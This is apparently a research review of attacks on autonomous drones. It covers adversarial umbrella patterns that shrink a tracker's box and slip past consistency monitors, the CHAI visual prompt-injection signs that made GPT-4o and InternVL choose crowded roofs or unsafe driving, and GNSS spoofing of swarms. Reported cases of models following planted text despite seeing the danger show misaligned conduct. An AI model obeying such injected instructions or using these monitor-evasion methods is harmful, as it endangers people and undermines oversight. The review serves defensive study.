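The progressive patterns scored 53.6 percent on average, the photos 36.0 percent and the simpler patterns 33.9 percent. A frame counts as a success if the box lies entirely within the umbrella, is smaller than a set fraction of it, and has a confidence above a set level. The score is the share of successful frames, averaged over strict and lenient limits on size and confidence, not the share of drones deceived. A pattern that always produced a confident box half the umbrella's area would score only about 50 percent.

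The photo did much worse with a different person in a different place, scoring 12.6 percent. The progressive patterns scored 34.0 percent without being recalculated. Someone preparing in advance for any drone in any street would therefore get more from a computed pattern than from a photo.

For the physical trials, the group printed the umbrellas and built a drone with PX4 and the same four trackers. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, from seven starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. The person stopped when the box reported by the tracker was as large as at the start, which is where a flying drone should stop.

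In every trial, with every pattern, the drone ended within 9 metres, the range of the net gun, but some trials began closer than that. The results at half a metre, where a person can hit the drone with the umbrella, are much more informative. Both progressive patterns brought the drone that close in every trial, and the four simpler ones never did.

This is good evidence that the geometry works with real prints and a real camera. However, the drone was carried rather than flown, so it did not sway, overshoot or look down from a height. The attackers also had access to the trackers' internals.

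### Three drones from the shop

The group then tested three commercial drones whose software it had not seen, with ten flights each. Xie told Military.com, in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), that the team chose them because they were leading products with a significant share of the market. Only the umbrella with the human-like figure made against MixFormer worked on them.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
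|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

In one flight the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun. In another, the DJI controller's screen showed the tracking box shrink to a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forwards at 5 metres a second and descended at 2.5. This shows that the shrinking box caused the drone to approach, rather than some other reaction to the umbrella. With only ten flights, the six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

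Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro avoided crashing because it checks its tracking state in ways that the two lighter drones do not. DroneXL (2026) adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. Both may be right, but the starting distances alone could explain the difference. To bring a drone within half a metre, the box must shrink to 25 percent of its true height if the drone starts at 2 metres, and to 4 percent if it starts at 12 metres. The same umbrella design also produced no crashes in the carried trials, which began at 6 metres or more.

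None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten control tests, so hiding behind an umbrella is not enough. Another computed pattern with very similar colours also failed. But the group reports no flights against an umbrella with an ordinary photo of a person. Since the one pattern that worked looks like a person, it is hard to tell how much of its success came from the calculation rather than the resemblance.

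All the drones tested in flight followed people from 12 metres or less. In the video tests, some patterns worked at 30 or 40 metres. Skydio makes a police drone with a zoom camera that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away. The tests provide very little evidence about whether the umbrella would work against a drone like that, and its target would probably not know when to open the umbrella. An umbrella of this kind also would not protect anyone from an attack drone, which is designed to fly into whatever it tracks.

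### Transfer, and what it means for a fleet

The researchers also tested each pattern on the trackers it was not made for. The simpler patterns scored 13.1 percent on average and the progressive ones 4.0 percent. The human-like figure that later deceived all three commercial drones scored highest, at 18.2 percent. The progressive patterns probably transfer badly because each exploits the details of one model, whereas any tracker trained to follow people responds to something that looks like a person.

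These scores allow a rough estimate of how much a fleet gains from using several models. The table shows one pattern's average score across a fleet split equally among one, two or four trackers, if the attacker has the internals of only one.

| Pattern | One tracker | Two trackers | Four trackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 53.6% | 28.8% | 16.4% |
| Simpler | 33.9% | 23.5% | 18.3% |

A second tracker nearly halves the progressive pattern's score, and with four trackers the attacker does slightly better with the simpler pattern. Using different trackers therefore reduces the damage and pushes the attacker towards patterns that seldom pull a drone all the way in from a distance. The scores come from video frames, so the percentages do not translate directly into drones lost.

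An attacker can reduce this benefit by computing one pattern against two models at once, as the group did to get past some of the defences below. If he recognises the make of drone following him, he can also choose an umbrella to suit it. Using different brands does not guarantee diversity. In the commercial tests, one print deceived drones from both DJI and HoverAir, although they are separate companies whose software presumably differs a good deal.

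Each additional model gives the owner another piece of software to train, test and update. Using several models makes most sense where one pattern could otherwise affect the whole fleet, for example if a police force used the same tracker on every drone and someone sold umbrellas designed to fool it. Even then, the shared weakness would lead to many separate captures over weeks or months, giving the force time to notice and respond.

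### Checks for consistency

The monitors in the previous section would not detect this attack. They compare a drone's motion with its motor commands, which agree here because the drone flies forwards as commanded. To detect the attack, a monitor would have to find something wrong with the camera software's output. Xie and colleagues tried three monitors that attempt this.

PercepGuard classifies the tracked object from the shape and movement of the tracker's box over the last ten frames. It raises an alarm if the tracker is following a person but the box does not behave like a pedestrian's. VOGUES runs two more neural networks, one that detects people and one that estimates the positions of their limbs. It raises an alarm if the detector's box does not match the tracker's, or if the limbs do not move as a person's would.

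| Check | Alarms in normal tracking | Alarms with an ordinary umbrella | Alarms with the original pattern | Alarms with a pattern designed to be consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard did fairly well until the researchers added its rules to their calculation, so that the false box kept human proportions. Its detection rate then fell to 2.8 percent, barely above its false alarm rate. The pattern against MixFormer scored only slightly lower than before, at 76.8 percent instead of 78.7, and the one against another tracker improved.

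VOGUES is harder to judge. It still raised an alarm more than half the time, because the pattern could not deceive the extra detector in every frame. But an ordinary umbrella set it off even more often, so an alarm mostly means that the target has an umbrella. The test was not entirely fair to VOGUES, which was designed to follow several objects at once. Its designers also had not released one of its networks, so Xie and colleagues had to train a replacement.

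Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the drone does after one. If it only stops approaching and waits until it can see the person again, a drone filming a walk in the rain will sometimes hang back, which is harmless. Under the same rule, a suspect can end a police drone's pursuit with any umbrella, though the police lose only that pursuit and not the drone.

The third monitor, VisionGuard, checks the drone's motion for sudden changes that its earlier motion does not explain. Xie and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with a drone and a person moving in a straight line for about 13 seconds. It missed the attack at every setting they tried, including settings so sensitive that normal tracking triggered the alarm. VisionGuard relies on false detections flickering from frame to frame and making a vehicle jerk. But a tracker's bounding box changes smoothly, and a drone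 closing in on the umbrella flies much as it would when following a person who is walking away.

As with the stealthy attacks on motion sensors, the drone needs accurate information from a source outside the attacker's control.

### Measuring the distance another way

A rangefinder supplies that information. With a reliable distance measurement, a drone could stay at least, say, 3 metres from whatever is in front of it. That rule would prevent the crashes but not capture, because a net gun reaches 9 metres. To avoid capture, the drone would have to back away when the measured distance falls well below the distance at which it started.

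DroneXL suggests also checking the camera against satellite positioning and inertial sensors, but these locate the drone, not the person. They would help only if the person carried a beacon or a phone that reported its position, which a suspect will not do.

Extra sensors add expense and weight and shorten flying time, which matters most on the smallest drones. Zhou and colleagues note that laser and radar rangefinders are often too large and expensive for drones, so makers use stereo cameras instead. DoubleStar showed that a stereo camera can be deceived too, but adding one would still make the umbrella attack much harder. The attacker would have to aim two projectors at the lenses of a moving drone, from within 8 metres in daylight, while also holding the umbrella and making it look further away than it is. No one has demonstrated the two attacks together.

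A drone might also estimate distance roughly without a new sensor, using its known height and the angle at which its camera looks down at the target. From 5 metres up, a person standing 10 metres away on level ground appears about 27 degrees below the horizontal, and one standing 5 metres away appears 45 degrees below it. A pattern that changes the size of the box does not change this angle much. The method would need only some added software, but it would fail on slopes, and Xie and colleagues did not test it.

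### Making the tracker itself more robust

In adversarial training, developers add pictures containing attack patterns to a model's training data, labeled with the correct answers. The model then makes fewer errors on similar patterns, but training usually takes longer and the model usually loses some accuracy on normal pictures. A new kind of pattern may still fool it.

Certified patch defences give a guarantee against patches up to a stated size. In a simple version, a model classifies 100 small parts of a picture separately, and each result counts as one vote for the picture's label. If a patch can touch at most 20 parts, it can change at most 20 votes, and each changed vote can reduce the correct label's lead by two. When the correct label leads by more than 40, no patch of that size can overturn it, whatever its design. But small parts contain less information than the whole picture,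 so the model makes more mistakes even when there is no attack. Classifying many parts also takes time.

Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence made for single-object trackers. Existing defences protect a choice between labels, but a tracker outputs the position and size of a box, and it isn't obvious how to combine results from different parts of an image into one box. Certified defences also need most of the evidence to remain visible, and an umbrella can cover most or all of the person. In that case, a tracker that reliably reported the target as hidden would be safer than one that always output its most likely box.

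One existing defence for trackers cleans each picture before the tracker uses it, but it was built against faint changes to pixels, not printed patterns. It also repeats a slow calculation for every frame, and a slow tracker is more likely to lose a moving person. A detector trained to find the printed patterns, as Van Etten's results suggest, might be quicker, though an attacker could include that detector when calculating the pattern, just as Xie and colleagues included PercepGuard.

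### Stalkers, suspects and the makers

Bell (2026) writes in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* that criminals might use the umbrella to escape police drones, and that someone being stalked could use it to get rid of the drone following them. Chen, who led the research, calls the discovery a "double-edged sword" in an interview for Magill's (2026) *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, and thinks it could lead to products for potential stalking victims.

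On present evidence, the stalking victim may have the easier task. Shrinking the tracking box modestly is enough to bring a small drone within reach if it follows from 2 metres, and the printed figure did this with two such drones in most flights. The umbrella is also unlikely to alarm passers-by. In the group's survey of 200 people, 79 percent saw nothing abnormal in an umbrella on a dry day, and only ten people picked the patterned one as the most suspicious of nine. But some of the collisions in the tests happened at high speed, which can hurt the person holding the umbrella.

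The researchers informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing anything. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". But the researchers' main examples are police work, border patrols and stalking, and DJI's statement lists public safety among the intended uses. Centrum.cz reports that neither company has announced a date for a fix. A manufacturer might be able to fix the problem for this one print fairly quickly by retraining its tracker on pictures of the umbrella. Protecting against new prints would probably require the drone to measure distance in a way that does not depend on the size of the box.

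## Written signs that redirect drones run by vision-language models

The umbrella made a drone misjudge distance, but the drone was still trying to follow a person. Some experimental drones leave more of the decision to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models can read text in images, so an attacker can try to change what the drone does by putting words in front of its camera. If the model treats those words as an instruction, the attack is called a visual prompt injection.

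### From picture to decision

Suppose that a drone over a city develops a fault and has to land at once. In a design that Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked, the drone photographs the roofs below and sends the picture to a vision-language model, with a written prompt asking which roof is free of people and obstacles. The model answers "left" or "right", and an ordinary flight controller takes the drone there. In symbols,

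*y* = *f*(*p*, *I*)

where *p* is the prompt, *I* the picture, *f* the model and *y* its answer. The controller acts on *y* alone, so an attacker who can change *y* can choose the roof.

Designers like this arrangement because it may cope with situations the drone wasn't trained for. An ordinary detector outputs only the labels it has learned, while a vision-language model can draw on general knowledge to judge an unfamiliar roof. It can also use a "road closed" sign or a handwritten warning.

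One component of the model converts the picture into the same kind of numbers that represent the prompt, and the language component processes both together. Words in the picture can therefore affect the answer much as words in the prompt do. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that pixels carry no record of who wrote the text they show, so the model cannot reliably tell a genuine warning from an attacker's. Software that outputs only boxes and labels does not have this weakness. Some other models output movements instead of text, and an attacker can plant backdoors in them during training.

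### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") is a black-box method, meaning the attacker only sends the model pictures and reads its answers. The attacker also knows the drone's task and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the drone's maker gives the model. Burbano and colleagues say such prompts often appear in product documentation or leak. That seems plausible for a commercial product built on a public model, but much less so for a military drone.

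The attacker also needs a place for the sign. He might own the roof, or bring a screen and switch it off afterwards.

In the first stage of the search, a language model proposes short phrases, receives the results of earlier attempts, and produces about ten candidates. An optimiser then tests combinations of phrase and colours on a set of pictures and favours those that most often produce the answer the attacker wants.

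Using many pictures matters because the attacker does not know exactly where the drone will be when it takes its own picture. When the researchers designed a separate sign for each landing picture, the signs succeeded against GPT-4o 84 percent of the time on the pictures they were made for and 48 percent on new ones. A single sign designed for the whole set succeeded 73 percent of the time on the pictures in that set and 71 percent on new ones.

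### Landing, searching and driving

The main tests used still pictures and two models: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that a drone would reach over the internet, and InternVL2.5 8B, an open model small enough to run on board.

In the landing test, a simulated drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker put a sign on the crowded one. The second test used CloudTrack, which finds an object from a verbal description. An ordinary detector picks out the cars, and the vision-language model decides which one fits. The drone was searching for a police car, and the attacker put lettering on a civilian one. The third test used DriveLM, a driving system that asks the model a series of questions about six camera views before it chooses an action. The pictures came from real streets, and the sign was meant to make the system choose a dangerous action, such as driving on while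 pedestrians crossed.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Task | Model | No sign, new scenes | Sign, scenes used in the search | Sign, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| CloudTrack | GPT-4o | 0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| CloudTrack | InternVL | 15.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 |
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
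| DriveLM | InternVL | 33.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |

The introduction to *CHAI* gives 95.5 percent for CloudTrack, but no figure in the paper's results tables is above 92.5 percent. The last column, which *CHAI* calls transferability, shows success in new scenes, not on a different model.

The signs worked about as well against GPT-4o in new scenes as in the old ones. The InternVL results are harder to interpret because that model often gave the attacker's answer with no sign present. The sign raised the rate of that answer by only about 18 percentage points in the driving test. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o is easier to redirect because it reads text better. But that is little reason to prefer InternVL, which chose the crowded roof about a fifth of the time without any attack.

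The CloudTrack result also differs slightly from the other two because lettering on a car is a false label rather than an instruction. Convincing lettering might fool a police officer too, whereas a person looking at the crowded roof would see the crowd regardless of the sign.

Burbano and colleagues then ran the landing task as a continuous simulation, with changing height, angle and light. One roof was clear and the other was strewn with debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but went to the debris-strewn roof in 92 percent of runs when there was one. The model's explanation was that the clear roof looked empty but had nothing to indicate it was safe.

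Adding artificial rain to the pictures did not stop the attack. Against InternVL, the signs did about 10 points better in the rain in both drone tasks. Rain alone might make InternVL worse at the task, and without results for rainy pictures that have no sign, it is hard to say how much of the increase the sign caused.

### A small robotic car

In a physical test, the researchers parked one small robotic car in the path of another. They printed the signs and placed them on the parked car or beside it. An attack succeeded if the model's command was to go forward when the moving car should have stopped.

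GPT-4o did so in 88 percent of trials with the sign on the parked car, 93 percent with the sign beside it, and 4 percent with no sign. InternVL's rates were 54, 42 and 17 percent, so the "at least 87 percent" in the paper's introduction applies only to GPT-4o.

These rates seem to come from photographs taken by the car's camera in different positions and lighting, so they measure wrong commands, not collisions. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) says the printed signs overrode the car's navigation. No printed sign was tested on a flying drone.

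In one explanation, GPT-4o included the obstacle and the risk of hitting something if the car moved forward, but still directed the car forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. The model had already detected the danger, so a better camera would not have helped.

### Signs that did not work

A sign with a written command often fails to change what the software does. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, DriveLM with GPT-4o correctly stopped despite two plain signs with instructions to go ahead. When the researchers changed the second sign's colours but kept its wording, the software's decision changed from stopping to going.

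To separate the two effects, the researchers tested signs with only the wording or only the colours optimised. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours alone succeeded 6 percent of the time, those with optimised wording alone 26 percent, and those with both 73 percent. With CloudTrack, colour made little difference. Optimised wording succeeded 87 percent of the time in plain colours and 92 percent in optimised ones. The researchers do not know why colour sometimes matters so much. This makes defence harder, because a drone that ignores a plain sign in a test may still follow the same words in different colours.

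Signs can also work without being obvious to bystanders. In the researchers' examples, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English each made DriveLM turn left.

Computed patterns, like those used against trackers, did worse than the signs. In the landing task, a pattern covering 5.5 percent of the picture succeeded 10 percent of the time, and one covering 64 percent succeeded 40 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because this test used a third model, LLaVA.

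### Do newer models resist better?

The two main models in the CHAI tests date from 2024. Work published in 2026 covers newer models, but mostly on robot arms, smart glasses or software agents, and does not show steady improvement.

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on pictures from smart glasses that had printed notes in the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed notes about whether a path was safe 88 percent of the time and notes about which way to go 23 percent of the time. For the newer Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 0 and 54 percent. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model in the study, followed both kinds every time. The Claude models were generally among the more resistant.

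In the tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5 resisted the misleading texts because it ignored nearly all texts. With no defence in place, it followed none of the misleading ones and only 3.7 percent of the helpful ones. A drone with such a model might also ignore a genuine warning that a roof is unsafe.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports that malicious instructions placed in the material software agents work on succeeded 26.3 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6 percent against the later GPT-5.4. The small GPT-5-Nano had the lowest rate of the three, at 8.4 percent.

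A drone maker can't assume that a newer or larger model is safer, and would have to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use. Using several models would help against some signs but not others. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) showed 20 printed notes to three models that were planning a robot arm's movements. GPT-4o followed the notes in 27 percent of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29 percent and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5 percent. Several notes worked on one or two models and almost never on the rest, but two notes that hadn't been optimized for any particular model worked often on all three, with average success rates of 80 and 67 percent.

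Distance protects drones to some extent. In the smart-glasses tests, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 67 percent at 1 metre to 29 percent at 2.5 metres. With the same camera, letters must be 20 times as tall to look the same size from 50 metres as from 2.5 metres, so an attacker would need a surface such as a roof rather than a sheet of paper.

### Warning the model, checking its plan and hiding the text

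Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences on their pictures of the robot arm's tabletop. The first was a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene. The second was a separate call to the same model to check the plan against the operator's order. In the third, text-recognition software found any writing and covered it before the model received the picture. The table shows how often the attacks still worked.

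| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An operator could add the warning to a whole fleet in minutes at almost no cost. But even with it, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time when the operator's order spelled out a full sorting rule. More detailed orders did not generally help either. Without defences, spelling out the rule raised the attacks' success rate against Gemini from 21 to 41 percent, apparently because the notes then had a rule to replace.

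Covering all text worked perfectly here because the task required no reading. A drone that delivers parcels to numbered doors could not use this defence. The software also has to find the text before covering it, which is harder with a tilted sign far below the drone than with a note on a table.

Li and colleagues tried a compromise, a filter that uses a language model to score how likely each piece of text is to be a malicious instruction and blurs only the high-scoring ones. This cut the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100 percent to between 12 and 15 percent on the three tasks where the model had been most vulnerable. The rest of the text stays readable, but the filter may give a low score to a sign that states a falsehood politely.

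The robot-arm tests also suggest a simple alarm. In 99.9 percent of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Software could hold any decision whose explanation mentions a sign until a person or another sensor confirms it. However, genuine signs would also trigger the alarm, and an attacker might look for signs that the model follows without mentioning.

### Separating reading from deciding

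Chang and colleagues divide the work into three calls to a model. The first lists all the text and symbols in the picture. The second compares them with the user's order and labels each one helpful or misleading. The third plans the action, with the misleading text marked to be ignored.

In picture-editing tests with GPT-4o, a filter that removed every embedded instruction stopped all the misleading instructions but also all the helpful ones. The three-call system let through 0.7 to 5.3 percent of the misleading instructions, depending on the type of attack, and kept 81 to 100 percent of the helpful ones.

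The middle step is essential. With the first call alone, misleading instructions succeeded more often against Gemini (36.0 percent, up from 5.5) and Claude (29.1 percent, up from 11.5), but less often against GPT-4o. Copying a sign into the prompt turns it into typed text, which some models follow more readily. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that typed attacks worked about twice as often as those shown in images on Claude, and about five times as often on GPT-4o.

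When the second call labels a sign as helpful, the system drops the user's order and plans from the sign alone. An attacker whose sign passes for a legitimate safety notice would then have more influence than before. Chang and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that deceiving both the reading and the judging step is harder than deceiving one model. But in the umbrella tests, one of the defences failed once the attackers included its rules in their calculation. The equivalent test here would use a sign designed to deceive the judging step as well.

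Three calls also take longer than one. If each takes a second, a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 30 metres instead of 10 before it gets a decision. The delay hardly matters when a drone is hovering over two roofs, but it could matter a great deal when one is flying between buildings.

This defence has come closest to being tested on vehicles. Chang and colleagues show it working on edited street photographs and on a recreation of the CHAI landing attack, where the defence rejected the sign because there were people on the roof. They report single examples without success rates. None of these 2026 studies measured how often a defence works on a moving car or a flying drone.

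### Training and authentication

Burbano and colleagues propose training models to disregard commands in pictures and adapting the certified defences developed against adversarial patches, but they tested neither approach. Training faces the same difficulty as filtering, because a model that drives a car must still obey some written commands, such as stop signs.

Authentication would let a robot accept instructions only from signs whose origin it can verify. The Santa Cruz group plans to study this, but Burbano and colleagues doubt that it can work in public places, where a robot may need to respond to strangers, such as a road worker with a handheld sign. The slides for the conference version of *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) add that some signs move, so a stored map of genuine signs would be incomplete.

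### Checking the action instead of the text

Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot must decide whether an instruction is appropriate given its physical state, surroundings and mission. One way to do that is to check the action the model proposes rather than the text. They did not build or test such a check, but their test cases show where it might help.

Restricting the model to a short list of actions would stop the most extreme attacks, such as a sign that tells a drone to reboot in mid-air. It would not have stopped the attacks in the tests, which made the models choose the wrong action from an already short list. The landing model could only choose between two roofs, and the driving model chose from a few ordinary manoeuvres.

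A map could rule out a roof that is too small or in a forbidden area, but it does not show whether people are standing on it today. Adding a thermal camera might reveal the crowd, and adding a laser rangefinder might reveal the debris. Even an ordinary person detector on the same camera would help, because it does not interpret text. If it missed the crowd 5 percent of the time, independently of the sign, an attack that succeeds 71 percent of the time would succeed about 3.6 percent of the time (0.71 × 0.05). The attacker could also try to hide the crowd with an adversarial pattern, but both attacks would then have to work on the same image.

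The check would have to allow for errors. A drone with a failing battery must land somewhere, so a detector that wrongly reports people on every roof should not be able to rule out every roof. Ranking the roofs by risk or switching to a verified fallback controller would be better than vetoing them.

In the CloudTrack case, a map or rangefinder would not help, because neither can show whose car it is. The police could check the drone's answer against a position report from the missing car's transmitter, if that still works.

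### How far working drones use these models

The drone systems that Burbano and colleagues describe are research projects. Besides CloudTrack and emergency landing, they include a planner for disaster response and a model that infers the weather from onboard pictures. The researchers also say that several commercial controllers let such models control a drone. This makes the attack relevant to products, but it doesn't show how many drones in daily use depend on a vision-language model. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the two professors who led the work, told UC Santa Cruz that he expects these models to play a major role in future robots, particularly those that deal with people.

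## A swarm that agrees on a false position

A single drone can check its satellite position only against its own other sensors. Drones in a group can also measure the distance to their neighbours and compare it with the positions those neighbours report. This works well when an attack affects one drone, but it can fail completely when the same error affects all of them.

### Checking positions against measured distances

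Two drones can measure the distance between them by timing an exchange of short radio pulses. Ultra-wideband radio, a common choice, can do this with an error of about 10 centimetres. The measurement does not use satellite signals, so a GNSS spoofer cannot alter it.

Suppose three drones hover in a line at 0, 10 and 20 metres, and a spoofer shifts the middle drone's reported position to 15. The reported positions imply gaps of 15 and 5 metres, but the radios measure 10 and 10. Both mismatches involve the middle drone, and the outer two drones' reported positions still match their measured separation of 20 metres, so the error is almost certainly in the middle drone's position. The mismatch remains after the middle drone flies back 5 metres to correct its apparent drift. It then reports the expected 10 metres, but the radios measure gaps of 5 and 15.

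A simple detector raises an alarm if, for any pair of drones,

|*D* − *d*| > θ

where *D* is the distance between the two reported positions, *d* the measured distance and θ the tolerance. *GPS-Spoofing Attack Detection Mechanism for UAV Swarms* (2023) proposes a check of this kind. The detector in *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (2023) considers the whole group at once and tests whether any arrangement of the drones fits both the reports and the distances.

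Such checks also detect spoofing from a single transmitter, like the regional spoofers in the Ukraine war, because drones 10 metres apart would all report nearly the same position.

### Voting when some members lie

A spoofed drone reports a false position, but its software is still working as designed. A Byzantine member is worse because it may report anything, including a different false position to each neighbour. A captured drone with altered software could tell one neighbour that it is to the north and another that it is to the south, and both messages would carry valid signatures. The usual defence is for the drones to share the messages they have received, to expose contradictions, and then to follow the majority.

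How many liars a group can outvote depends on the method. In *Geocaching inspired resilient path planning for drone swarms*, the drones start without knowing their route and work out each waypoint together. The correctly working drones complete the route if the number of faulty ones is less than

(*n* − *d*) / 2

where *n* is the number of drones and *d* the number of dimensions they fly in, two or three. In three dimensions, ten drones can therefore tolerate three faulty ones, and 100 drones can tolerate 48. The researchers tested the method in simulations that included jamming and spoofing.

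### Spoofing one drone to crash another

If one drone in a swarm has a false position, the rules that hold the swarm together can lead another drone into a collision. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman searched for such cases in *SwarmFuzz* (2023) by fuzzing, a testing method in which software tries many inputs until something fails. They extended the search in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026).

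In the swarms the researchers studied, the drones exchange positions, and each one adds up several velocities to decide where to fly. One points towards the destination, others point away from obstacles and from neighbours that are too close, and others point towards neighbours that are too far away. In the researchers' example, five drones approach an obstacle and the fifth is about to pass it. The attacker spoofs the fourth drone, which moves away from the fifth. The formation rule pulls the fifth drone after the fourth more strongly than the avoidance rule pushes it away from the obstacle, so the fifth drone hits the obstacle. The cause is hard to find afterwards because the fifth drone's own satellite position was accurate throughout and the spoofed drone flies on undamaged.

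Whether the victim hits the obstacle depends on how long the spoofing lasts. If it is too short, the victim still passes the obstacle on its original side, and if it is too long, the victim passes on the other side. The 2026 search therefore looks for pairs of drones in which the longest possible attack on one makes the other change sides, then repeatedly halves the range of durations until it finds a collision.

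Each simulated mission used one of two published control algorithms: Vicsek, which has been used to fly a real swarm of 30 drones, or Olfati-Saber. The table shows the percentage of missions in which the search found at least one way to make an unspoofed drone collide or stop making progress. Each percentage comes from 100 missions that had no collisions without an attack.

| Search and control algorithm | False offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
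|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 search, Vicsek | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 search, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| 2026 search, Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| 2026 search, Vicsek | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| 2026 search, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| 2026 search, Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The original search averages 48.8 percent, and the new one averages 60.2 and 86.5 percent. The original search found nothing against Olfati-Saber.

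These percentages count the missions in which the search found at least one attack that worked, and it could try many on each mission, so they are not an attacker's chance of success. With five drones and a 10-metre offset, the original search succeeded in 49 percent of missions, but in 8 percent when it chose drones and timings at random. A real attacker would need to know the algorithm, the route and the obstacle's position, and would have to spoof one drone without affecting its neighbours. But someone who knew all that could run the same search beforehand. Successful attacks against the Olfati-Saber algorithm lasted only 1.15 seconds on average.

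The missions also differed, with one obstacle for Vicsek and 14 for Olfati-Saber, so the table doesn't show which algorithm is safer. Yao and colleagues attribute the higher rates for Olfati-Saber to collisions between drones, which the original search did not look for. In one case, a drone gets stuck between an obstacle and its neighbours, and another drone flies into it. Larger swarms did worse partly because they started in the same area as smaller ones and so were denser.

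Voting does not help, because the spoofed drone sends the same false position to every member, so they already agree. Measuring the distances between drones would probably help, because both algorithms avoid collisions using GPS positions alone, and a 5-metre position error is large compared with a ranging error of 10 centimetres. But the check would have to work within about a second, and Yao and colleagues did not test such a check.

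### A shift that changes no distance

Now suppose that the spoofer adds 5 metres to all three reported positions in the earlier example. The drones at 0, 10 and 20 metres report 5, 15 and 25. The gaps are still 10, 10 and 20 metres, exactly as the radios measure them. For any two positions *a* and *b* and any common shift *c*,

(*a* + *c*) − (*b* + *c*) = *a* − *b*

so no test that uses only relative positions can notice the shift, however many drones take part. A vote is no better, because all the reports agree. The autopilots then correct the supposed error by flying 5 metres the other way. The drones end up at −5, 5 and 15 metres while reporting 0, 10 and 20.

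In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), Park and Yoo studied a slow version of this attack, in which the common offset grows by a few centimetres a second. They rebuilt the whole-group detector described above and set it to raise a false alarm in 5 percent of normal runs. It flagged 1 of 60 attacked runs. Chance would produce about three alarms in 60 runs, so there is no sign that the detector responded to the attack. The simpler distance check also performed close to chance.

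A drone's own state estimator has more information, because inertial sensors measure the drone's real motion. ArduPilot's built-in alarms did not go off during the attack. But Park and Yoo analysed each drone's innovations with their own monitor and detected the shift in all 20 runs at each of four rates (2, 5, 10 and 20 centimetres a second). The monitor also raised an alarm in one of ten normal runs, but ten runs are too few to establish its false-alarm rate.

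The monitor caught the attack in all ten runs with a drift of 1 centimetre a second, but in only one of ten at half a centimetre a second. At the slower rate, a swarm would be 18 metres off course after an hour.

Even a reliable alarm would not give the drones their true position, because those that switched to inertial sensors would start from an estimate that the attack had already shifted.

### Whether an attacker could transmit it

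These simulations introduced the false offset directly in software. An attacker would have to produce it by radio, using counterfeit signals that each drone receives as if it were at its own shifted position.

*GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) came close to this with two receivers. The method uses a separate transmitter for each satellite, placed a few kilometres away in roughly the direction of the genuine signal. At 1,000 metres from the point where the counterfeit is exact, the distance between the two receivers' reported positions was wrong by 0.97 metres on average. The error is smaller nearer that point, and an attacker can move the point along with the swarm.

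In their August paper, Park and Yoo cited a proof that a coordinated spoofer could shift up to nine receivers without any distortion. But in their November paper, *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), they argue from an older proof that an exact shift of five or more receivers would need transmitters as far away as the satellites. Real attackers have to transmit from much closer, which leaves a trace in the signals even when the calculated positions look right.

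The trace comes from the shape of the radio wave. A wave from a distant satellite is practically flat by the time it reaches the swarm, whereas one from a nearby transmitter is still curved. A drone at a distance *q* from the middle of the swarm, measured across the signal's direction, therefore receives the signal later than a flat wave would arrive. The extra path is about

*q*² / (2*r*)

where *r* is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the middle and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, this is 20 centimetres. For a real satellite it is less than a millimetre. The attacker cannot remove the curve by changing the timing, because any added delay is the same for every drone.
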